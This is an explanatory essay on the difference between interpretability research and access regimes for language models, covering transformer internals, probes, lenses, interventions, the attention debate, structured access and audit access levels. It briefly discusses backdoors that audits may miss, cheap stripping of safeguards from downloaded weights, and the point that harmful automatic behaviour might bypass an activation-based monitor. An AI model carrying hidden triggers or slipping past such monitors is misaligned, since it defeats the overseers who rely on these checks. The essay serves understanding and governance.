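# Interpretability and access restrictions for AI models: two questions often treated as one

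## The parts of a language model and two questions about them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on these models. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs. An access regime is the set of rules and technical limits that determine who can send a model questions, retrain it, examine the numbers inside it or copy it. Researchers work on interpretability, while developers and governments mostly decide access. People often confuse the two in public debate, assuming that a model is understood because anyone can download its files.

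Keeping the two questions apart requires some knowledge of what is inside a model, because "seeing how it works" can mean seeing any of half a dozen things. A very short prompt from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, is enough to show them: "What is the capital of France?"

### One prompt, from text to answer

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among them.

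A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into **tokens**, which are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. The France question becomes about seven tokens, including the question mark. The program then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, often thousands long. At this stage, "capital" gets the same list as it would in a question about bank capital or capital letters. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* likens this list to a definition without context, good enough for guessing that "pie" often follows "apple".

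Context comes from the layers, of which a large model has dozens in a stack. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. A layer contains several attention heads, and for every token each head computes a set of shares, adding up to 1, over that token and the ones before it. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of one head at position i as a sum, which in simplified notation is:

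output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, over all positions j up to and including i

Here x(j) is the list of numbers at position j, a(i, j) is the share that position j receives, and W is a grid of numbers belonging to the head. Together, the shares are the head's **attention pattern**. Later tokens never receive a share, so *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives the pattern as a lower triangular matrix, a grid with only zeros above the diagonal. For seven tokens, that leaves 28 shares per head. The fourth token, "capital", takes nothing from the sixth, "France". The question mark comes last and can take from both, which is useful because the model predicts the next token from the numbers at the last position.

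The second part of the layer, the feedforward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the numbers at that position by one grid, applies a fixed non-linear function to the results, and multiplies them by a second grid. Both parts of the layer add their results to the running list at each position, and the next layer starts from that sum.

These numbers are of two kinds, and the difference matters in nearly every argument about access. **Weights**, also called parameters, are the numbers that training fixes: the lookup table, the W of every head, and the grids in the feedforward networks. A large model has billions of them, stored in files, and they are the same for every prompt. **Activations** are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing one particular input, such as x(j) at each layer. They are lost afterwards unless someone records them. Weights are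 like the rates printed on a tax form, and activations are like the figures one taxpayer enters on it.

Ferrando and colleagues follow common usage in calling the shares a(i, j) "attention weights". The name can mislead, because the model computes these shares afresh for every prompt, so they are activations. "Attention pattern" is a safer name.

After the last layer the model multiplies the numbers at the final position by one more grid, which yields a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A **log-probability** is the logarithm of one of these. If a token has probability 0.9, its log-probability is about −0.11; at probability 0.001 it is about −6.9. People use logarithms here because the probability of a whole passage is a product, with each token's probability depending on the tokens before it:

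P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Logarithms turn that long product of small numbers into a sum.

Ordinary software then picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

Before its answer, a reasoning model produces a **chain of thought**, which is text for its own use, generated by the same procedure. In OpenAI's example, the reply to the France question contains a summary of that text, followed by a message with the answer and an empty list where log-probabilities could go. The summary mentions giving the reply a hint of the city's charm, and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris." A chain of thought consists of tokens, like the answer, and is not a record of the activations. How faithfully it reflects the computation is a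 separate research question.

### Who normally sees which part

A chat user types prompts into a website or an app. An API customer's software sends prompts to the same models and receives replies through an **API**, or application programming interface, which is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The API offers more settings than the chat window. In both cases the model stays on the developer's machines or a partner's.

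**Downloading** a model means copying its weights, and enough code to run them, onto one's own machines. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss allow this. The download usually leaves out the training data and training code, so the Open Source Initiative distinguishes open weights from open-source AI. IT-Online's *What is Open Weights?* (2026) reproduces part of the Initiative's statement.

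**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights. A developer can fine-tune a closed model on its own servers with a customer's examples, and the customer can then use the altered weights without holding them. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) is therefore right that users cannot install closed models, but a little too strong in saying that they cannot customise them. People who have downloaded a model can alter it however they like, including its safeguards, even if the licence forbids it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one model by the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing.

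| Part | Chat user | API customer | Someone who has downloaded the weights | Developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | Own text only | Own text and a token count | All | All |
| Weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attention patterns and other activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | No | For some models, a few top tokens | Yes, for every token | Yes |
| Raw chain of thought | Usually a summary or nothing | Usually a summary or nothing | Yes | Yes |
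| Visible answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is idealised, because a developer can keep its weights from most of its own employees. The first two columns describe closed models.

Most providers place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before a chat user's text, so users see only their own part of the prompt. Filters may also change or block the answer before the user sees it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that an outsider cannot tell which features of a closed product's behaviour come from the language model and which come from the rest of the system.

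Access to log-probabilities varies between APIs and changes over time. Michaelov and colleagues found that some APIs supply them for text the model has produced. They knew of no closed model since the early systems GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that let customers get the full distribution or the probability of a token they chose, and of none that gave out internal states. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one customer posted an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, but added that GPT-5.1 had returned some.

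A company can give different access to the chain of thought for different models. OpenAI gives API customers an optional summary, but gpt-oss, which it released with open weights, produces its raw chain of thought for whoever runs it, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Anthropic gives API customers a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field.

Downloading is also less of a hurdle than the table suggests. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service that lets researchers read the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free on its machines. The developer must still have released the weights to someone who will give others this access.

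### The two questions

One can ask how the model produces its output for the France prompt, and who is allowed to do what with the model. The first question calls for an explanation, and experiments can test whether it is right. A list of people and their permissions, like the table above, answers the second.

Someone with every permission in the table may still be unable to explain how the model produces its answers. Suppose a model has 50 layers and 5,000 numbers at each position (invented figures, but realistic in size). A person who has downloaded it can record 7 × 50 × 5,000, or 1.75 million, unlabeled activations from the running lists alone before the first word of the answer appears. Somewhere in the arithmetic, "France" and "capital" combine to make "Paris" likely. Interpretability researchers try to find out where and how this happens, and they disagree about what would count as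 having found it. Developers are in much the same position with their own models, even though they have access to everything in the table. CNN reported in August 2026 that the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic were starting to behave in ways their makers had not intended and could not predict.

The question of how a model works is easily confused with the question of how it is distributed. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, confuses them when it credits open-weight models with "transparency about how they weigh inputs and generate outputs". The developer of such a model has published its weights, so anyone can run it and observe the numbers it computes. Much interpretability research cannot start without that access, but researchers would still have to discover how those numbers generate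 the outputs.

This does little harm in a think-tank commentary, but in a statute it can mean that lawmakers who want an explanation end up requiring only disclosure. Representative Don Beyer co-sponsored the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US House in March 2026. He complained that consumers lack the tools "to understand why a model gives a particular response", according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). The bill addresses this with information about how developers build their models. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, developers would have to disclose summaries of their training data, their data governance, the computing power they used and the precautions they take on sensitive topics. These documents could help a bank choose a model, and they might well expose a skewed data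 set, but a rejected loan applicant could not learn from them why the model produced that particular rejection. The bill also exempts "fully open-source" models. That is reasonable if the aim is disclosure, because their developers have already published the data and the code, but Beyer's complaint applies to those models just as much.

The opposite mistake is to treat a ban on access as a remedy for not understanding a model. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary in a letter to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese models. According to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he argued that the models' weights may contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret input, and that "auditing produces limited assurances". The House committees likewise warned that Chinese models can differ in ways that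 ordinary evaluations may not detect. Among other measures, they recommended banning the models from government systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

There is a decent case for such a ban as a precaution, since it keeps a model away from anything important if nobody can rule out a backdoor. The committees also had other reasons, including American dependence on Chinese suppliers, which a ban does affect. But nobody learns anything about the models from a ban. Depending on how its drafters treat research, it could even stop government and contractor staff from running the tests that might find a backdoor. Weak auditing would also remain a problem, because an evaluation that misses a hidden behaviour in a Chinese model can miss one in an American model too, and agencies would still rely on the same evaluations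 after the ban.

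## Interpretability: what counts as understanding how a model works

Representative Beyer wanted to know why a model gives one particular response, and Senator Cotton wanted to know whether a model might misbehave on some secret input. Both wanted to understand a model, but an explanation that satisfied Beyer could fail to answer Cotton's question. Researchers have used the word "interpretability" for both aims and for several others. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticized papers for claiming interpretability without defining it, and sorted out the meanings in use. Its list is still a good place to start, although much of it doesn't work for models of today's size.

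### Lipton's meanings, and which of them survive

Lipton divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers anything else that helps people understand its outputs afterwards.

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean that someone understands the mechanism, but other authors use it to mean access. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, take their definition from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which defines transparency as how accessible a system's internals and training are to a user. Under this definition, a system is perfectly transparent if all its code and training data are shared. A model that nobody understands would therefore be perfectly transparent if its developer published everything about it, but it would still be a black box by Lipton's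 definition.

Lipton's strictest kind of transparency is **simulatability**, which means that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. A model with 7 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 220 years per token, which is too long under any plausible reading of "reasonable".

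**Decomposability** requires every input, weight and step to have a plain meaning, as when a branch of a medical decision tree represents "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The weights of a large model have no such labels because they come from training rather than an engineer's choices. Decomposability is still a goal of much of mechanistic interpretability, which uses a model's weights and activations to look for meaningful parts larger than a single weight.

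**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton pointed out that deep learning has no such guarantee, and even if it did, a rejected loan applicant would learn very little from the proof.

Post-hoc explanations are still easy to get when access is restricted, since any chat model will explain its own answer if a user asks. Lipton also counts similar past cases and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input where a small change would most affect the output. Such explanations can be plausible but wrong. He compares them to the way people attribute admissions decisions to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is race or sex. Rozario and Čevora add that common techniques disagree about which inputs mattered, and even whether an input raised or lowered the result. They cite a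 study in which most developers settled such disagreements arbitrarily, for example by choosing their favourite method.

### A network with nothing hidden

A network of three lines is enough to separate having the numbers from understanding them:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This is a small version of the feedforward part of a transformer layer.

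| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has six weights and one constant, and anyone can run it in their head. A person could still fill in all four rows of its truth table correctly without noticing that the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Understanding the network means recognizing that it computes exclusive-or, a description that is not included in the weights.

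One can also explain how the network does it. h1 counts the ones. h2 stays at 0 unless both inputs are 1, and the last line subtracts it twice, which cancels the count of 2. The outputs alone cannot confirm this account, because a network with a different design gives the same four:

y = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

Holding the second relu at 0 and running each network again tells the two apart. In the original network, only the last row changes, from 0 to 2, as the account of h2 predicts. In the alternative, the row with inputs 0 and 1 changes instead, from 1 to 0.

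The explanation also works only for some inputs. If both inputs are 0.5, the original network outputs 1, which we wouldn't predict from "exclusive-or". A fuller account is that the output rises as the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 1, and falls after that.

Understanding how a model produces a behaviour means having an explanation that is much shorter than the model's calculation. The explanation must also correctly predict what the model will do on inputs that weren't used to develop it, and what will happen when someone alters the parts of the model it describes. Interpretability is both the search for such explanations and the resulting understanding.

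Both tests are harder to run on a model with billions of weights. The small network has only four possible inputs, so researchers can check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁵ possible seven-token prompts, and any one of them could trigger a backdoor. Researchers therefore have to test a sample and report how often the account was right.

The parts are also much harder to identify. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, compares AIs with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in it, since they had put each one there for a purpose. In a language model, a single activation may respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents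 concepts as patterns across many activations, and has more patterns than activations, with only a few patterns in use at any moment. If so, looking up what one activation means is the wrong approach.

### What the main methods do

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is 8, but the prompt never mentions a spider. The model may work out "spider" first, or it may have learned a shortcut from "webs" and "legs" to "8". The example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic of its own models.

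The researcher could begin with the attention patterns. These might show that a head at the last position attends strongly to "webs", but not what information it takes from there.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained on recorded activations. Here the researcher would record activations on many prompts that imply a spider and many that imply other animals, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on fresh prompts, the activations contain the information. The model may still not use it, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. Each probe also detects only the concept the researcher thought to look for.

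The **logit lens** requires no training. It takes W_U, the grid that normally turns the last layer's numbers into token scores, and applies it to an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the list of numbers at one position in that layer, and norm is a rescaling that the model applies anyway. If "spider" ranks near the top halfway through the layers, the model has probably computed it by then. The method assumes that earlier layers encode things the same way the last one does. This is roughly true of late layers, but the results from early layers are often unreadable.

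A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …, with nearly every f equal to 0

The d's are the patterns, usually called features, and each f is the strength of one feature. This fits the superposition hypothesis, and researchers don't have to pick the concepts beforehand. But training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, and researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for, typically from the texts that activate it most. The resulting label is a guess that needs testing.

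In all of these methods, the researcher only observes the model. In an **intervention**, the researcher changes activations while the model runs and watches how the output changes. The researcher can delete a pattern (ablation), add one (steering), or paste in activations from a different prompt (patching). *If Anyone Builds It* describes a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, on a small Llama model that answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the activations that responded most strongly at the word "bigger" were ones Transluce had linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the site's authors, applauded when he saw this, but noted that a similar bug in a five-line program would have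 been trivial to fix.

In **circuit tracing**, researchers estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output for a single prompt, and draw the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. For the spider prompt, they might hope to see an arrow from "webs" to a spider feature, and another from that feature to "8". The estimates treat the network as linear near that prompt, so the graph is a hypothesis about one case, and researchers need to intervene on the network to test it.

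All of these methods need activations, weights or both, so customers of closed models cannot use them.

### Do attention patterns explain outputs?

Attention patterns look more like ready-made explanations than anything else inside a model does. Software can display them as highlights over text, and readers can easily take the brightest words as the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace tested this idea in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mostly on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word. Their LSTMs had a single attention step near the end.

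"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether the share of attention a model gives each word explains its output. If it does, the shares should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different shares should lead to a different output. The paper compared the shares with gradients, which measure how far the output moves when a word's input changes slightly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. The paper also searched for shares as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged, and very often found some. In one hostile film review, the original attention highlighted "waste". When the attention was rearranged to favour "was", the classifier still gave the review a score of 0.01, which is firmly negative.

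In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that attention scores agree only weakly with gradients, but they rejected the argument from rearranged shares. A model computes its shares with weights learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted theirs from outside, separately for each text, and did not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second explanation does not make the first one false.

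They backed this up with experiments. When they forced the model to attend equally to every word, its scores on two news data sets hardly dropped, from 0.942 to 0.934 on one and from 0.964 to 0.960 on the other. Attention contributed almost nothing there, so those data sets could not settle the question. They also gave the LSTM's attention shares to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On hospital records of diabetes patients, this network scored 0.40 with equal shares, 0.70 with shares it learned itself and 0.75 with the LSTM's. They then trained a rival model to make similar predictions with different attention. With the rival's shares, the simpler network scored only 0.50 on the diabetes records, but on anaemia records it did just as well as with the LSTM's.

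The dispute was partly over the word "explanation", but rearranging the shares can also leave an output unchanged for a mechanical reason. A share sets only how much a head takes from a position, and the result also depends on what is stored there. An LSTM has processed the surrounding words by the time it computes its attention, so the numbers at "was" can already contain much of what matters about "waste". Jain and Wallace's results are consistent with this. In simple networks where each position holds only its own word, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 for both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts. Transformers mix context into every position at every layer, so the problem should be at least as bad for them.

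There was little direct evidence about transformers at first. *The elephant in the interpretability room*, a 2020 paper, observed that the debate mostly featured simple LSTM classifiers, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head at once. They tested this on four small transformers, the largest with about 3 billion weights. In the models where they report the change, attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but two of the four models performed no better. A third showed early signs of getting worse, and in the fourth gains and losses cancelled out.

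Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes the processing and does not drive it. That seems fair for averages. But intervening on all heads at once cannot show that any particular head has no effect, and they confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances, while their null results are for longer ones. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes that some individual heads follow interpretable rules, such as attending to a fixed offset or a grammatical relation.

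Some newer work tries to explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns by how features interact and add this explanation to attribution graphs. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* looks for features with a provable causal effect on the patterns. Researchers still lack tools for this kind of analysis, according to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. For now, an attention pattern is a clue to where information may have travelled, but claiming that it explains an output requires evidence from an intervention.

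### How far the field has got

Nobody has explained a whole language model in a way that passes both tests. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and it later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. According to If Anyone Builds It, a partner at the firm conceded the point when pressed. The site's guess is that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, a range wide enough to suggest how little anyone can measure here.

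Researchers do have tested accounts of particular steps, and Gurnee and colleagues provide one of the best from 2026. They began by improving the logit lens. Their version, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the activations by a correcting grid J:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Each layer has its own J, which measures how a small change in each number at that layer would alter the numbers at the last layer, at the same position and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. Averaging shows what a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say, regardless of its role in any one prompt.

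On the spider prompt, this lens gave "spider" at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, leaving the other activations unchanged, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. This fits the idea that the model first identifies the animal and then finds its number of legs, and it would be hard to explain if the model went straight from "webs" to "8". On 50 prompts of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap made the predicted answer the model's top answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

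The "spider" pattern might also contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case swapping the animal would insert part of the answer too. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number.

They also tried the same swap on different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had been faint in the lens, and it worked poorly on number words.

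The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for the passage's language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This may be the most informative result, because the model evidently uses another representation of the language for routine writing, one that the swap did not change.

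Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns they can read to a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for a small store of information that many brain processes can draw on. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and the swap results do not depend on the comparison. Anthropic invited responses from outside experts and collected them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They had discussed the work with one of the Anthropic researchers while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to peer review than to an independent replication.

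Much remains unexplained even in the cases that worked. The spider swap shows that the model uses "spider" to reach "8", but not how it gets from one to the other. The patterns that the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. In the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and the researchers do not know whether there is nothing to find or the lens cannot read it. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model relates them. The researchers have not found what causes a concept to enter the workspace.

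They also cannot predict whether the model will use these patterns at all on a new task. This is the most serious gap for someone with Cotton's worry. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for monitoring models but do not call it sufficient, because a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might bypass the workspace, as the Spanish continuation did.

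## Access: who may do what with which part of a model

Gurnee and colleagues could replace the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations because Anthropic was studying its own model. A paying customer can give the model the same prompt but cannot record or change its activations. Both have "access to Claude", so the phrase doesn't make clear which of these things someone can do.

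### Four questions about a permission

An **access regime** consists of permissions, and each one answers four questions:

- Who may do it? It could be the public, paying customers, vetted organizations, a regulator or a few of the developer's own staff.
- With which component? Outputs, log-probabilities, activations, weights and training data all count separately.
- Which operation? The main ones are querying the model, reading its internals, fine-tuning it and downloading it.
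- Under what conditions? Developers can ask for payment or proof of identity, set usage limits, monitor requests or attach a licence.

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) uses nearly the same breakdown. It divides access by group of people, aspect of the model and style of access, and treats the circumstances as part of deciding who gets what.

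Not every combination of action and component makes sense. For example, nobody can fine-tune a model's answer. Access to one component can also reveal facts about another. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reports that outsiders used OpenAI's API and a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models.

Anyone who downloads a model can also perform all the other operations on it, and the developer can impose conditions only through a licence, which is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly ruled out military use.

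### How recent releases answer them

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Organizations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). About a week later, OpenAI announced on a page for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, that the model was available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. Access was off by default for enterprise customers. Prices started at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

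Most of these customers cannot use all of the model's capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company would not name them. Astra also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, so two people can send the same prompt and get different answers.

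OpenAI had taken a similar approach with an earlier model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders. Many of these defenders had faced frequent refusals from the leading models.

Anthropic went further and gave the two versions of its model different names. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model. Fable is for general use, with safeguards that block some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer of these restrictions, and Anthropic offers it only through its trusted access programmes, according to the announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The technology site tbreak reported that only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1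 at first.

At the other end are open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, both from 2024. Here are all of these releases sorted by the four questions:

| Release | Who | Component | Operation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Paying ChatGPT users and API customers | Outputs | Query | Payment, refusals, monitoring, tighter limits for higher-risk accounts |
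| GPT-6 Astra, advanced cyber work | Selected testers, then Daybreak Blue | Outputs | Query | OpenAI's approval, monitoring |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Paying customers | Outputs | Query | Payment, blocks on some high-risk tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Approved organizations | Outputs | Query | Anthropic's approval, fewer blocks |
| Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek v3 | Anyone with the hardware | Weights, and everything computed from them | Query, read internals, fine-tune, download | The developer's licence |

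The four rows for closed models have the same entries under component and operation. As far as Anthropic has announced, a Mythos customer gets a model that refuses fewer requests than a Fable customer's does, but no more access to its activations. Both products use the same model under different access regimes, so the weights do not determine the regime. An explanation of how that model computes its answers would apply to both products, apart from their safeguards.

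### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Astra and the two Claude products are examples of **structured access**, in which a developer lets people use a model in controlled ways without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases the idea on a model being both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can inspect and copy, but it is also a tool that can write essays or sort social media posts. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

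Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the file does not work nearly as well. Researchers at Microsoft built a chatbot called DialoGPT and worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. No version of the file allowed only the harmless uses. Some users could not use the model at all, while others found a substitute for the missing code online and had full use of it.

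Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit what people do with the model, through software, such as trained refusals, or procedures, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. Open-weight models generally lack this second kind, which is why their safeguards can be so cheap to remove. Researchers have tried to build such controls into downloadable models, for example by adding weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them. Shevlane still considers it difficult to control software on someone else's computer.

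Controls on use can draw on interpretability techniques. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include classifiers that read activations to detect cyber abuse. These seem closely related to probes, and like probes, they can flag a request without anyone knowing how the model would produce its answer.

One objection to structured access is that it leaves the developer in charge, and the developer often has a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replies that a download lets each user do as they like but gives them no say over what anyone else does with the model. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead. That is a fair reply, but users would have a say only if they had some influence over whoever sets the rules. According to tbreak, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the current pair, worldwide in June 2026 after an order from the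 US government, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Customers in other countries lost access too, while someone in Dubai running a model from downloaded weights would not have been affected.

Shevlane also warns against equating structured access with secrecy about how a model works. An outside researcher could, for example, send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results.

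### Levels of release and shades of box

Solaiman's gradient of release orders models from those that only their developers can use to those whose components are all public. It covers models released from 2018 to 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
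| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not all other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM |

Access to a model can change over time, sometimes against its developer's wishes. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, so that it and its partners could study the risks between releases. In 2022 Stability AI planned a similar staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion and began with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

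The gradient is useful for describing trends. Solaiman found that developers increasingly restricted language models after GPT-2, and that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters tended to stay more open than larger ones. But a single scale cannot record the answers to four questions. For example, "staged" refers to timing, while "hosted" refers to the interface. Solaiman treats the choice between public and selected users as separate, since it can apply to hosted, API and downloadable models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would both sit at the API level, although very different groups of people can use them. Kembery and colleagues add that a spectrum can give the impression that a model's uses grow in proportion to its openness, which isn't necessarily true.

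People who test models usually describe access in terms of boxes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take the terms from software and security testing:

- **Black-box access** lets testers send inputs and study the outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds limited information from inside, such as some activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens.
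- **White-box access** covers weights, activations and gradients, and lets testers fine-tune the model.

An API customer who gets a few log-probabilities has a dark grey box. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for a very light grey box, where testers can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access is their term for access to information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including its training data, source code and internal test results.

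Definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code, but typically not the training data. An auditor whose contract promises "white-box access" should check whether that includes the code. Labels like "white-box" also don't specify who has access or under what conditions.

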